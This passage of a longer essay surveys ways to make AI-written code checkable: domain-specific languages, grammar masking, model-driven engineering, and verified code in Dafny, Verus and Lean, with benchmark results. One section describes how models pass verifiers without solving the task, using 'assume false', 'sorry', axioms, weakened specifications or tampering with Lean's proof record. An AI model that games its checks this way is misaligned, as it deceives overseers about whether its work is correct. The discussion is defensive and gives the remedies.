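cluster.tickUntilComplete(bobWrite);
var aliceWrite = alice.set(bytes(KEY), bytes("A"));
cluster.tickUntilComplete(aliceWrite);
var read = reader.get(bytes(KEY));
cluster.tickUntilComplete(read);
assertEquals("B", text(read));
```

The full version contains four calls that advance time and six conversions between text and bytes. If the model left out the second line above, Alice's write could begin before Bob's had finished. The program would still compile, but it would test a different situation.

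In the DSL that Joshi built on top of Tickloom, the whole test is about this long:

```java
scenario("Lost update via clock skew")
  .servers(ATHENS, BYZANTIUM, CYRENE)
  .clients(ALICE, BOB, READER)
  .client(BOB).connectedTo(BYZANTIUM)
  .client(ALICE).connectedTo(ATHENS)
  .given(g -> g.serverTimeAt(ATHENS, 1000)
               .serverTimeAt(BYZANTIUM, 2000))
  .steps(s -> {
    s.client(BOB).writes(KEY, "B").expectSuccess();   // time 2000
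    s.client(ALICE).writes(KEY, "A").expectSuccess(); // time 1000
    s.client(READER).reads(KEY).expectResponse(v -> v.equals("B"));
  });
```

The test no longer contains ticks or bytes, so the model can't get them wrong. But the DSL program also leaves out a detail that a reviewer might want to know, that the reader connects to Athens in the Java program. The omission makes no difference here, because a read consults a majority of the servers, and any two majorities of three servers share at least one server. In another of Joshi's scenarios, network faults force two readers onto different pairs of servers and they get different values. An unstated connection could change the result of such a test.

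### How staged interfaces reject a badly ordered scenario

The DSL consists of ordinary Java method calls, and Joshi uses Java's type system to enforce their order. Each call returns an object that offers only the calls allowed next. A simplified version of the types might look like this:

```java
interface NeedsServers { NeedsClients servers(String... names); }
interface NeedsClients { NeedsSteps clients(String... names); }
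interface NeedsSteps   { Scenario steps(Consumer<StepList> body); }

interface StepList     { NeedsAction client(String name); }
interface NeedsAction  { NeedsResult writes(String key, String value); }
```

A new scenario starts as `NeedsServers`, whose only method is `servers`, so the program doesn't compile if the model writes `.steps(...)` straight after the title. It also doesn't compile if the model writes `s.writes(KEY, "B")` without first choosing a client, because `StepList` offers only `client`. Each interface works like a state in an automaton and each method like a permitted transition, so the Java compiler enforces a small grammar through ordinary type checking.

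Java reports that it can't find a method called `writes` in `StepList`. This error message is less direct than Joshi's example in the domain's terms, "you cannot select an action before choosing a client", but it identifies the faulty step. The designer can make such messages clearer by choosing good names for the interfaces.

### A valid scenario that tests the wrong thing

Suppose the model swaps the two writes:

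```java
s.client(ALICE).writes(KEY, "A").expectSuccess(); // time 1000
s.client(BOB).writes(KEY, "B").expectSuccess();   // time 2000
s.client(READER).reads(KEY).expectResponse(v -> v.equals("B"));
```

The scenario still compiles, and the test still passes, because the reader gets "B". But Bob has now written last, so "B" is the latest value and no update is lost. The test would pass with perfectly synchronised clocks, so it doesn't show the effect of clock errors, although it is still titled as a test of them.

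No grammar or type rule can catch this mistake, because both orders are valid scenarios. A reviewer is more likely to notice it in three lines of DSL than in the Java version, if they know what a lost update is. A team could also run the test with the clocks synchronised and require it to fail. The original would fail because the reader would get "A", while the swapped version would pass, exposing the mistake.

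### Fewer errors, less authority and easier checking

People who recommend DSLs often combine three claims that need different evidence. One is that a model makes fewer errors in a DSL. This claim concerns functional correctness. Whether it is true depends on the model, the language and the task, and only experiments can settle it.

The claim that a DSL gives a program less authority is about the worst the program could do. If the refund DSL has no term for files, no program written in it can delete one, however incompetent or malicious the model is. This protection depends on a correct interpreter, which is part of the trusted base, but it requires no experiments on models. Fowler quotes the developer Nelson as saying that DSLs can "enforce hard security boundaries". One of Nelson's examples is a small language for safe search conditions in SQL. Such a language would suit the shop's search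 page, which combines several filters. The model would write `status = open and total > 50`, and the DSL's compiler would turn it into a query that keeps the values separate from the command.

However, a DSL can still be powerful. SQL is one of Joshi's examples, and `DROP TABLE orders` is a short, valid SQL command. A Kubernetes file can start any program and give it extensive access to the machine it runs on. Each language is limited to one field, but a program can do a lot of damage within it. A language reduces the risk of damage only if its designers leave out the dangerous operations.

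Tickloom's DSL doesn't limit authority at all, because it is embedded in Java. The last step of the scenario accepts any Java function that returns true or false, including this one:

```java
s.client(READER).reads(KEY)
  .expectResponse(v -> new java.io.File("orders.db").delete());
```

The `delete` call returns true if it succeeds, so this step passes exactly when the file is deleted. The model could also skip the function and put the same call on the line after the scenario. Staged interfaces restrict the order of the DSL's own calls but leave the rest of Java available.

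Joshi wants reliable tests rather than protection from a hostile author, so this is not an objection to the design. A team that wants protection can give the DSL its own parser, so that the Java compiler never processes the model's text. Or it can keep the DSL embedded in Java and add a checker that accepts only DSL calls with fixed values as arguments. `expectResponse` would then have to take a value such as `"B"` instead of a function. The team can also run the scenario in an isolated environment, where the code can't delete anything important.

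### Why some languages are easier to check

The claim that DSL programs are easier to check is partly about human readers, as in the example of the swapped writes. It is also about which properties of a program can be checked automatically. Rice's theorem explains why such checks are so hard for programs in a general-purpose language.

Suppose somebody had a checker that could tell, for every Python program, whether running it would delete the shop's orders. Take any program that leaves the orders alone, and give the checker these two lines:

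```python
run(program)
delete_orders()
```

Python reaches the second line only if the program finishes. A report from the checker that the orders would be deleted therefore means that the program finishes, and a report that they are safe means that it runs forever. The checker could thus determine whether any given program ever stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this. If one could, a programmer could write a program that runs the algorithm on its own code, then runs forever if the answer is "stops" and stops if the answer is "runs forever".

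Rice's theorem extends this argument from deleting orders to any other behaviour that some programs have and others don't, such as sending data abroad or refunding too much. The theorem applies only to checkers that must work for all programs, so it doesn't prevent anyone from determining whether a particular program, such as the four-line refund function, has the behaviour.

A language without unbounded loops blocks the argument at its first step, because every program in it stops. Suppose the refund DSL applies the first rule that fits:

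```text
refund 100% of price if returned within 30 days
refund 50% of price if returned within 60 days
otherwise refund nothing
```

The result can change only after day 30 and after day 60, so three cases cover every possible return:

| Days since delivery | Refund |
|---|---|
| 0–30 | 100% |
| 31–60 | 50% |
| 61 or more | 0% |

A checker can prove that no customer ever gets more than the price by testing one day from each row. A program with n such rules has at most n + 1 rows. If the model had put the 60-day rule first, the checker could report that the 30-day rule never applies. It can also compare two versions of a program exactly. If an agent changes 60 to 90, the checker can report to the reviewer that the change affects only returns from day 61 to day 90, which now receive half the price. No tool can make this comparison for every pair of Python programs.

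Removing unbounded loops from a language isn't always enough to make its programs checkable. If the language allows multiplication of integers of any size, a program without loops can test whether `x*x*x + y*y*y + z*z*z == 42`. The program stops at once for any three numbers, but mathematicians didn't know whether any numbers pass the test until 2019, when two of them found a solution in which each number has 17 digits. No algorithm can determine for every polynomial equation whether it has an integer solution. Limiting the size of the numbers makes the question decidable in principle, although the answer may take too long to compute. For example, a program with 60 independent yes-or-no conditions has more than 10¹⁸ combinations. Checkable languages, including policy languages such as Cedar, therefore restrict arithmetic and data as well as loops.

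These restrictions also exclude useful programs. The valid refund function that adds up item prices in a loop has no equivalent in the refund DSL above. The designers could add a term such as `total of items`, which always finishes because an order has a finite number of items, but they would have to anticipate the need.

### Python against OCL and Alloy

A model has seen an enormous amount of Python and perhaps very little of a given DSL. Delgado, Burgueño and Clarisó (2026), in *A framework for assessing the capabilities of code generation*, tested how much this matters for OCL and Alloy, two languages for stating rules about data. One task was to express the rule that a rear-end collision involves exactly two vehicles. In OCL, a model wrote:

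```text
context Accident inv:
  self.type = 'rear-end collision' implies
  self.crashedVehicles->size() = 2
```

The researchers used 182 such rules from about 30 fields, including road accidents. They varied the model, the prompt, the number of attempts and whether the model could repair its code, for a total of 98,397 generation tasks. Nearly all the Python code was well-formed, and up to 80% of it was correct. OCL and Alloy code was less often well-formed, and the well-formed code was less often correct. GPT-4o did best overall. Only 40% of the Alloy code from DeepSeek Coder 6.7B was well-formed, and fewer than 15% of those programs were correct.

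Some errors came from features missing from the languages. OCL and Alloy have no standard date type, so the models invented functions to handle dates. OCL's disadvantage shrank on rules close to its purpose, such as those about sets of related objects. This suggests that a DSL helps least when a task goes slightly beyond what the language was designed for.

Describing the field formally didn't reliably help either. Each prompt contained a plain-text description, a domain model or both, and no type of prompt was consistently best. This seems to be only weak evidence against the idea that a domain model gives the AI useful context, because the AI judge that scored correctness was given only the plain description and couldn't reward code for following the formal model. In the collision example, the OCL code uses an `Accident` class with a `type` field. The formal model has neither, because it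 calls the class `RoadTrafficAccident` and treats a rear-end collision as a separate class. A parser still accepts the code because it checks the grammar, not the names.

The scoring was also imprecise in other ways. A human reviewer rejected between 23% and 30% of the code the judge accepted, depending on the language. The automatic test for well-formed code favoured the DSLs, since 43% of the Alloy code it accepted failed a stricter manual check that included running Alloy's own tool, while the two checks agreed completely for Python. The real gap in well-formed code between Python and the DSLs may be larger than the main results show.

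The study tested only models from 2024 or earlier, and its prompts contained no examples of the languages. Joshi's claim concerns small languages with examples in the prompt, while OCL and Alloy are rich logical notations that many programmers find difficult. The results show that a formal, specialised language isn't automatically easier for a model, but they don't refute his narrower claim. One round of repair increased the number of correct solutions by 10–20%, but fresh attempts generally helped more.

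### A new language designed for models

*Anka* (2025) comes closer to testing Joshi's claim. It introduces a data-processing DSL in which each operation has exactly one form, whereas Python offers several ways to filter or combine a table. The paper compares Anka with Python on 100 tasks in eight categories. Models solved 95.8% of the tasks in Anka and 91.2% in Python. On tasks that required several operations in sequence, they solved 100% in Anka and 60% in Python.

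These results show that a model can do better in a language it has had little exposure to than in one it was trained on extensively. The evidence is thin, though. If the eight categories are about equally large, the multi-step category has only 12 or 13 tasks, and a 40-point advantage there would raise the overall score by about five points. The actual overall advantage is 4.6 points, so the model must have scored about as well in Python as in Anka on the other tasks overall. Anka's creators also chose the tasks used in the comparison. An independent test on tasks from real data teams would be much more convincing.

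*DSL-Bench* (2026) suggests that results for one language don't carry over to another. It tests the same models on several DSLs under the same conditions, using a syntax checker for each DSL and a test of whether programs do what the task asked. Performance varied more between DSLs than between models, and far more programs passed the syntax checker than the second test. A company that wants to know how well models write its DSL will have to test them on it.

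### Grammar masks for modelling languages

Constrained decoding can prevent the syntax errors that a model makes in an unfamiliar language. Netz, Reimer and Rumpe (2024), in *Using Grammar Masking to Ensure Syntactic Validity in LLM-based Modeling Tasks*, applied it to small languages built with MontiCore, a toolkit for designing DSLs. One of these languages describes the classes in a program and the relations between them, and another is a controlled form of English for requirements. Requirements in controlled English have to use fixed phrases so that software can process them. For example, a requirement that the right indicator blink within 500 milliseconds whenever the driver pulls the lever up would use a phrase such as `eventually holds within 500 Milliseconds`.

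The researchers gave several models the same prompts and examples with and without a mask, using synthetic tasks modelled on software engineering exams. They report that the mask greatly increased the share of outputs with valid syntax and reduced the need for carefully written prompts. The increase in valid syntax was almost guaranteed, because the parser that judged the outputs used the same grammar as the mask. The experiment mainly shows that masking works for these languages and that models usually complete their outputs.

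Netz and colleagues made sure that the outputs weren't empty, but they didn't analyse their meaning in depth. A requirement that gives the indicator 5,000 milliseconds, or makes the left one blink, would have valid syntax even if those details were wrong.

### Combining language models with model-driven engineering

In model-driven engineering, developers describe a system in a formal model, and software generates code or configuration files from it. A metamodel defines what the model may contain, including the types of objects and the connections allowed between them. *Metamodel-Guided Model Generation with Layered Constraints* (Ma, Lai and colleagues, 2025) uses metamodels to control what a language model produces. The project was originally called PRISM.

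Their method restricts the output with a mask while the language model writes, and then checks the finished result with tools from the field. A further check compares the result with the original request. Ma and colleagues illustrate the need for all three with a car component that must run every 10 milliseconds:

- If the timer has no name, the file has the wrong structure, which a mask can prevent.
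- If the timer refers to a component that doesn't exist, a check of the finished model can find the broken reference.
- If the timer runs every 20 milliseconds, the model is valid, and only a comparison with the request reveals the mistake.

The comparison with the request also protects against bad repairs. A language model could fix the broken reference by deleting the timer, which would satisfy the structural rules but leave the component without its regular trigger.

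The main experiment used AUTOSAR, a standard for car software with deeply nested files and strict ordering rules. All 60 runs passed. The researchers wrote a structured specification for each task, listing the required objects and values. Ordinary software then inserted fixed content and assembled the files, and in 49 runs it also cleaned up or recovered parts of the language model's output. Moving work from the model to predictable software is a sensible design, but the perfect score reflects the performance of the whole system, not just the model.

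A separate test isolated the effect of the mask. Qwen3.5 9B, a small open-weight model, produced a valid structure in 45 of 60 runs with the rules only in the prompt, and in all 60 with the mask. The mask achieved this even though it blocked the model's most likely token at fewer than 1% of the steps.

Rules that connect many objects were harder to satisfy. In an experiment with railway models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna passed all the checks at the first attempt in 23 of 72 runs. The number rose to 29 when the model reviewed its own work, and to 51 when it received error reports from the validation tools and the software rejected repairs that broke other requirements. Twenty of the 21 remaining failed runs violated the same rule about neighbouring signals, and most of the proposed repairs for it would have broken another requirement.

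With a stronger model, GPT-5.6 Terra, the tools' reports worked no better than self-review. In a single run of each of the 24 tasks, the model succeeded 18 times at first and 22 times after repair with either method. Detailed error messages may thus matter less as models improve, although one run per task is too little to be confident about this.

An earlier version of the paper shows that designs with a valid structure can still be faulty. GPT-5 generated 20 car systems of several components each, in 284 files. Every file had a valid structure, and a commercial design tool opened every system, but none of the systems passed when the researchers added checks of meaning within and across the files. In one complex system, the part meant to authenticate messages lacked some of the steps for creating and verifying the security tags, and opening the system in the design tool would not have revealed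 the omission.

### The cost of a language and the role of the domain model

A new DSL needs documentation, examples, a parser or type checker, and people to keep them consistent. It also has to change with the business. If the shop decides that gift cards aren't refundable, the refund DSL can't express this rule until somebody adds a term for gift cards and checks that existing programs still work. Teams under time pressure may instead allow ordinary Python in the DSL, which solves the immediate problem but brings back access to files and the network.

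None of the sources compares this effort with what it saves. Ma and colleagues say they did not measure the time needed to prepare a field or to review the results. In the earlier version of their paper, they extracted 1,161 rules from one AUTOSAR specification, which gives an idea of the scale. A carmaker can spread that work over many products, but a shop with a single refund function would do better to write it in Python and have somebody read it.

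Language models can help design a domain-specific language. Joshi used one to explore alternatives and criticise drafts, but he thinks people should make the decisions, because they need to understand the result. He also expects a good design to emerge from trying the language on real cases, and warns against writing a complete specification first and generating the language from it.

Fowler considers the domain model more important than the syntax. In his view, a DSL is one "projection" of the model, and others may be just as useful. The shop could put its most important rule in the definition of a refund:

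```python
class Refund:
    def __init__(self, order, amount):
        if not 0 <= amount <= order.price_paid:
            raise ValueError("refund must be between 0 and price paid")
        self.order = order
        self.amount = amount
```

A DSL, a web form and a JSON request could all create refunds through this class, and the same check would apply to each. The shop would keep the rule even if it later replaced the DSL.

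Joshi agrees that a well-designed library offers some of the benefits of a DSL without new syntax. A language model that has to use the existing `Refund` class has fewer choices to make, and a reviewer sees familiar terms. But if the language model writes in Python, its code can set `refund.amount = 5000` after the check has passed, or skip the class and send a payment directly. The domain model therefore only prevents accidental mistakes in programs that use it as intended. To limit every program, the shop has to put the check where the generated code can't avoid it, such as in the service that makes the payments.

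## Formal specifications and machine-checked proofs

The shop's `Refund` class checks the amount while the program runs, and only if the generated code uses the class. A proof can show before the program runs that it follows the same rule for every possible order. Someone first writes the rule as a formal specification. A model then writes the program and a proof that it meets the specification, and a separate checker accepts or rejects the result.

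Rice's theorem rules out a checker that could judge every program unaided, but this checker only has to confirm that the supplied proof holds. It rejects any program whose proof has a gap, even if the program is correct. The method is therefore sound but not complete. Its trusted base includes the checker and the specification but not the model.

### A sorting specification that an empty list satisfies

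Suppose the shop wants its refunds listed from smallest to largest. A first attempt in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, might require only that the result be in order:

```dafny
method Sort(a: seq<int>) returns (b: seq<int>)
  ensures forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < |b| ==> b[i] <= b[j]
{
  b := [];
}
```

The `ensures` line is a postcondition, a statement that must be true of the result. It requires that no amount in `b` be larger than any amount after it. The program ignores its input and returns an empty list. An empty list has no amounts that could be out of order, so Dafny accepts the program.

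The specification lacks the condition that the result contains the same amounts as the input:

```dafny
  ensures multiset(b) == multiset(a)
```

A multiset records how often each value occurs but not in what order. With this line added, Dafny rejects the program. If the shop compared ordinary sets, which ignore repetition, a program could turn `[20, 5, 20]` into `[5, 20]` and lose a refund. If it compared only the lengths, `[0, 0, 0]` would pass.

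The two conditions leave exactly one possible result for each input, because the smallest amount must come first, the smallest of the rest second, and so on. A proof guarantees this result for every list of whole numbers, whereas tests cover only the lists that somebody tried. If the shop sorted whole orders by date, either of two orders from the same day could come first, and the specification would need another condition if that mattered.

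The proof covers the returned list and little else. Dafny also proves that the program finishes, but not how soon. A program that tries every arrangement of the list would pass, although 20 amounts have more than 10¹⁸ arrangements. Some sorting methods finish faster when the list is nearly in order, so anybody who can time the program learns something about the data, a leak known as a side channel. By default, Dafny also lets a method print text, so `Sort` could write every refund to a log that outsiders can read and still meet its specification.

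### Automatic solvers and explicit proofs

To prove a real sorting program correct, the model has to state why its loops work. Suppose the program takes the amounts from `a` one at a time and inserts each in the right place in `b`:

```dafny
while n < |a|
  invariant 0 <= n <= |a|
  invariant forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < |b| ==> b[i] <= b[j]
  invariant multiset(b) == multiset(a[..n])
{
  b := Insert(b, a[n]);
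  n := n + 1;
}
```

An invariant is a statement that holds before the loop starts and after every round. Here, `b` is always in order and contains exactly the first `n` amounts. Dafny turns the program into logical formulas and passes them to Z3, an automatic solver, which has to establish three things:

1. The invariants hold at the start, when `b` is empty and `n` is zero.
2. If they hold before a round, they hold after it.
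3. When the loop ends, they imply the postconditions.

The solver looks for a counterexample to each, and Dafny accepts the program if the solver proves that none exists. The model sometimes has to add a hint, such as a statement that the first `n + 1` amounts are the first `n` and one more, and the solver completes the rest of the proof. If the solver runs out of time, Dafny rejects the program.

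Verus applies the same approach to Rust. Its proofs have to account for machine limits such as overflow, which happens when a sum is too large for the space reserved for it. Dafny's ordinary integers can't overflow because they have no upper limit.

In Lean, a proof assistant that mathematicians also use, the author supplies the proof explicitly. The sorting specification becomes a theorem:

```lean
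theorem sort_correct (a : List Int) :
    (sort a).Pairwise (· ≤ ·) ∧ (sort a).Perm a := by
  sorry
```

The first half of the theorem states that the result is in order and the second that it is a rearrangement of `a`. The word `sorry` marks a missing proof, which the model has to supply, for example by proving the claim for the empty list and then showing that it still holds when one more element is added. Commands called tactics automate some of the steps, but a small program called the kernel checks the finished proof, so a faulty tactic can't get a false theorem accepted. Dafny users have to trust much more software, including the solver and the translation into formulas, but Lean generally requires more work from the author.

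### Success rates by language

*A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) is the largest test of this approach. Vericoding is the paper's term for having a model write verified code from a formal specification. The researchers collected 12,504 specifications in the three languages and tested nine models. Each model had five attempts on most tasks and received the checker's error messages after each failure.

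Some of the tasks came from two smaller Lean benchmarks, *VERINA* (2025) and CLEVER, which also test whether a model can write the specification. Bursuc and colleagues gave models the specification, so the table covers only programs and proofs. The last row compares CLEVER's Lean tasks with Dafny and Verus versions of HumanEval, the exercises CLEVER adapts.

| | Dafny | Verus | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
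| Best single model, all tasks | 67.5% | 30.9% | 17.9% |
| At least one of nine models, all tasks | 82.2% | 44.3% | 26.8% |
| At least one model, VERINA tasks | 87.3% | 46.8% | 25.4% |
| At least one model, HumanEval or CLEVER tasks | 93.2% | 26.1% | 8.1% |

The widely quoted rates of 82%, 44% and 27% pool the results of all nine models, so a typical task got up to 45 attempts. The table also doesn't isolate the effect of the language, because language models translated many of the specifications and sometimes weakened them.

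The gap between Dafny and Lean is still large, and part of it is probably due to how the experiment was set up. A person writing Lean sees after each step what remains to be proved, while the models saw this only five times per task. Bursuc and colleagues also suspect that the models' Lean training data was mostly mathematics. The models easily wrote programs but struggled with the proofs, and longer solutions failed more often. Most tasks need fewer than 100 lines of code, so these results are weak evidence of how the models would do on a large application.

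### CLEVER a year later

In *CLEVER* (Thakur, Lee and colleagues, 2025), a model receives a description in English. It must write a specification and prove that it is equivalent to a hidden reference specification, and it must also write a program and prove that the program meets the reference. In the original evaluation, which allowed ten minutes per task, the best systems managed both on one task out of 161.

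*Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) repeated the test with coding agents that could run Lean and search its libraries.

| | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Kimi K2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification proved equivalent to the reference | 67 of 161 | 60 of 161 | 46 of 161 |
| Program proved against the reference | 104 of 161 | 105 of 161 | 77 of 161 |
| Both | 59 of 161 | 56 of 161 | 35 of 161 |
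| Program proved against the agent's own valid specification, on tasks without fixed defects | 96.2% | 90.4% | 75.2% |

For Claude, the first and third rows include an extra run in which it could submit several specifications. The models, tools and time limits all differ from the original evaluation, so the rise from 1 to 59 can't be credited to better models alone. Tools also seem to matter. In a preliminary study on the sound parts of CLEVER and VERINA, agents based on Claude Code did best, and Harmonic's prover, Aristotle, did nearly as well. Models trained to write a whole proof at once did much worse.

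The percentages in the last row are less certain than the counts above them, because an agent's specification counted as valid if the agent itself judged it a permissible reading of the English description. Sosso and colleagues inspected Claude's judgements and found them reliable, but there is no proof that they are correct.

They also concluded that 80 of the 161 reference specifications were arguably wrong. The CLEVER team reviewed all of these findings and accepted them. This matters beyond the benchmark because the team are specialists who wrote the references by hand and tried to exclude specifications with trivial solutions.

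In 48 of the 80 flawed references, the mistake lay in how the rule was written in Lean. The most common mistake of this kind, found in 15 references, was to write "P and Q" instead of "if P, then Q". For the shop's refunds, the correct rule is "if the return is within 30 days, the refund equals the price". The faulty version is "the return is within 30 days and the refund equals the price". No program can meet the faulty version, because a customer may return an order on day 31 and the program can't change the date. In another 12, the parts of a formula were grouped wrongly, as happens when brackets are missing. Misreadings of the English description were also common, occurring in 21 references.

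Proving programs correct exposed only about half of the flawed references. On most of the others, the agents proved a program correct against the wrong specification, which Claude did for 34 tasks. *AuXSpec* (2026) reports a similar result from 300 Lean problems. In its test set, 14 specifications contained errors, and a reader found nine of them after a theorem about the wrong specification had already been proved. Proof attempts exposed two errors that the reader had missed.

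### Passing the checker without solving the task

A model can also get past a checker without writing a correct program. Bursuc and colleagues looked for known tricks and for others that turned up in their experiments. The simplest is to switch the checker off from inside the code:

```dafny
{
  assume false;
  b := [];
}
```

An `assume` statement makes Dafny accept a claim as true without proof. If the claim is false, the solver accepts every postcondition, including the one about the multiset, because anything follows from a falsehood. In Lean, a model can leave `sorry` in place of a proof or declare the desired theorem as an axiom. A model can also replace the specification, for example with `ensures true`, which every program meets.

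Such tricks have simple remedies. Bursuc and colleagues searched the model's text for forbidden statements and inserted it into a fixed template, so the model couldn't change the specification. They also expected models to open a comment in one block and close it in another, so that the checker would ignore the specification in between, but no model tried this. Sosso and colleagues likewise rejected any output that contained `sorry` or `axiom`.

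These filters may not stop a hostile author. Lean can run programs while it processes a file, and those programs can tamper with Lean's record of what has been proved. A cautious team would therefore process the file in an isolated environment and have a separate copy of the kernel recheck the proofs.

A weak specification is harder to guard against, because a model that exploits one breaks no rule. Bursuc and colleagues inspected five random successes for each language and source of tasks. About 9% of the specifications were too weak, and another 15% were poor translations. Where a Dafny specification allowed a trivial solution, the models gave one. Some Lean tasks came with unit tests, which could serve as an additional check on the finished program. A test that checks whether `[3, 1, 2]` is sorted correctly would catch the program that returns an empty list.

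Comparing two specifications has a trap of its own. CLEVER accepts a model's specification P as equivalent to the reference Q if the model proves

∀f. (∀x. P(f, x)) ↔ (∀x. Q(f, x))

The theorem states that any program f meets specification P on all inputs exactly when it meets specification Q on all inputs. If no program can meet either one, the theorem is true even if P and Q are unrelated, because both sides are false for every f. Claude proved two such empty equivalences. Sosso and colleagues suggest comparing the specifications input by input, or requiring a working program that meets each of them.

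### Astrogator and short queries about server configuration

Most people who ask a model for code can't write Dafny or Lean. *Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts* (Councilman, Fu et al., 2025) describes Astrogator, a system whose specifications look almost like English. It checks programs in Ansible, a language for configuring servers. The user confirms a short query such as `install numpy`, and Astrogator determines whether the model's program does what the query describes.

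Astrogator translates the query and the program into a simple language that describes changes to a computer's state, such as new files and installed packages. It then runs both with symbols in place of specific values and compares the changes. A handwritten knowledge base supplies details that the user may not know, such as that the NumPy package is named `python3-numpy` on Debian, a version of Linux.

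Councilman and colleagues had six models each write ten programs per task for 21 tasks, 1,260 programs in all, and ran them on virtual machines to see which were correct.

| | Accepted by Astrogator | Rejected by Astrogator |
|---|---|---|
| 334 correct programs | 277 (83%) | 57 (17%) |
| 926 incorrect programs | 70 (8%) | 856 (92%) |

Only 27% of all the programs were correct, compared with 80% of those that Astrogator accepted, so one in five accepted programs still failed its tests. The researchers wrote all the queries themselves, so the experiment didn't test whether ordinary users would confirm an incorrect query.

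Of the 70 wrongly accepted programs, 61 would have worked under assumptions that didn't hold on the test machines. One task was to copy a file already on the remote server. Forty-nine programs copied a file from the controlling computer instead, which gives the right result only if the two files have the same contents. Astrogator lists such assumptions in its output and relies on the user to reject the unreasonable ones.

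Seven other programs did what the query described but also did something harmful. When the task was to restart a server if necessary, some programs always restarted it. Astrogator allows additional actions because a correct program may need them, for instance to install a tool first. That makes sense for functional correctness but provides little protection against damage, because a specification that lists what must happen doesn't automatically forbid anything else.

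Most of the correct programs that Astrogator rejected used a valid alternative to the answer stored in its knowledge base. For example, the knowledge base stored the address of a code repository with `.git` at the end, although the address also works without it. Councilman and colleagues think they can fix this by letting the knowledge base store several answers. They are less sure how to handle commands that run arbitrary shell code.

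### Turning written policies into logic

Many organisations already have rules written in ordinary prose, such as a refund policy. Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks, or ARC, translates these rules into logic and checks a chatbot's statements against them. Turning prose into a specification is also a problem in program verification, though ARC doesn't verify programs. Bayless, Buliani and colleagues published a first account of ARC in November 2025, and *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, by An, Bayless and colleagues, describes it as a public service.

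ARC first uses a language model to translate the policy, passage by passage, into variables and logical rules. Software checks the rules for contradictions and unused variables. Domain experts can then read the rules in structured English, correct them and test them on examples. When the chatbot makes a statement, up to three models separately translate it into the same variables. A solver compares the translations, and at the strictest setting ARC continues only if all three agree. The solver then determines whether the statement follows from the policy, contradicts it, or could be true or false depending on facts not given.

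An and colleagues illustrate this with a park that charges $50, or 75% of that in the low season. Seniors get 40% off but pay a $10 processing fee. Visitors can pay part of the price with credits that cost 60 cents each and are worth a dollar, but doing so limits the discount to 25%. A 10% tax applies to the final expense. A senior with $35.40 asks whether that is enough in the low season, and the chatbot answers no. The total is $35.75 without credits but $35.34 with 15 credits, so $35.40 is enough. The solver finds this case and shows that the chatbot's answer is wrong, although two Claude models had judged it correct.

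The result depends on how ARC translates the tax rule. Its formal version taxes what the visitor actually spends, including the reduced cost of the credits. If the park meant to tax the admission price before credits, the total with credits would be about $35.94, and the chatbot would be right. The solver computes correctly under either reading, but only someone who knows what the park intended can choose between them.

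An and colleagues report a soundness of 99.4% for ARC at its strictest setting. They define soundness as one minus the share of all decisions that are wrong approvals, which differs from the usual meaning in logic and allows some errors. A system that approved nothing would score 100%. ARC approved 179 statements, of which ten were wrong, or about one in 18. It recognised only 169 of 1,131 valid statements, or 14.9%. Claude Sonnet 4.5, acting as a judge with extended reasoning, recognised 55.0%, and about one in 14 of its approvals was wrong. ARC is thus more cautious than the judge, but its approvals are only slightly more reliable. ARC also produces a logical explanation that an auditor can check.

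A translation can be wrong even when the solver returns the same result for it as for the correct formula. *Beyond Solver Verdicts* (2026) gives an example in which reversing a "greater than" sign changes a formula's meaning, yet the solver finds both versions satisfiable. The shop could make the same mistake by requiring a manager's approval for refunds below 200 euros instead of above, which would let the larger refunds through without approval. Both rules are consistent, so checking satisfiability would not reveal the mistake.

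### Whether people will check the specification

Livshits prefers other safeguards to formal verification because of developers who accept every change by default. Unless the whole process is automatic, these developers must repeatedly confirm specifications, resolve ambiguities and decide what to do about programs that fail, which makes them the weakest part of the system. His examples are Astrogator and ARC.

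Astrogator's results give his argument some support. It accepted 70 incorrect programs, all of which would have run if the user clicked "accept" without reading its list of assumptions. By reading the list carefully, the user could have rejected up to 61 of them.

Supporters reply that a specification is much easier to review than a program. The sorting specification has two conditions whether the program has ten lines or a thousand, and it stays the same when an agent rewrites the code. Councilman and colleagues add that a user should check a precise query instead of a summary of the finished code, because a summary can sound reasonable and still hide subtle errors. Bursuc and colleagues imagine a future in which people write only specifications.

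Experiments suggest that even short specifications can be hard to judge. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) showed 62 people formal rules for a robot team playing capture the flag. Participants decided whether the rules guaranteed a win, allowed some losing plans, or allowed no plan at all. They were right 45% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. They tended to judge that the rules guaranteed a win, and when the rules allowed the team to lose, they were wrong more often than right. They were almost as confident in their wrong answers as in their correct ones.

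Participants who knew formal methods did somewhat better, but they tended to be overconfident. Presenting the rules as English text or as a decision tree, rather than as a formula, made no measurable difference. Most participants had little experience with formal logic, and rules about movement over time are harder to read than the two sorting conditions. The results therefore apply more to end users than to trained engineers. Engineers find the notation difficult too, according to *A User Study for Evaluation of Formal Verification Results and their Explanation* (2023), which surveyed 41 people at Bosch, a German engineering company.

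A different kind of help worked much better in *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis* (Vatsa, Hall and Eiers, 2025). Participants reviewed changes to cloud access policies, which determine who may read or alter which data. A tool computed which requests each policy allows and summarised them in readable form. With these summaries, accuracy on the hardest part of the task rose from 39% to 93%. The summaries may have helped more because they described a policy's consequences, whereas the English versions in the game experiment restated the formula. However, the two studies used different tasks and people.

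The shop can apply the same idea to sorting. Before approving the first specification, a reviewer could ask a tool for the simplest program that meets it, and a program that always returns an empty list would be hard to overlook. For ambiguous prose, *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) has a model formalise each requirement several times and uses a solver to compare the versions. If they differ in meaning, the reviewer needs to decide what the requirement should say. The comparison can't reveal a misreading that all the versions share.

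Models may also be able to review specifications. GPT-5.4 identified 76 of the 81 CLEVER tasks with a flawed reference or helper function, and Kimi identified 62, both without seeing Claude's findings. By comparison, Sosso and colleagues report that *Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier* (2026) flagged 18 CLEVER tasks using property-based testing, which tries a specification on many generated inputs. But if nobody else checks the specification, the reviewing model becomes part of the trusted base. That may be acceptable for catching honest mistakes, but it would defeat the purpose of the proof if the shop is worried that the models themselves are unreliable.

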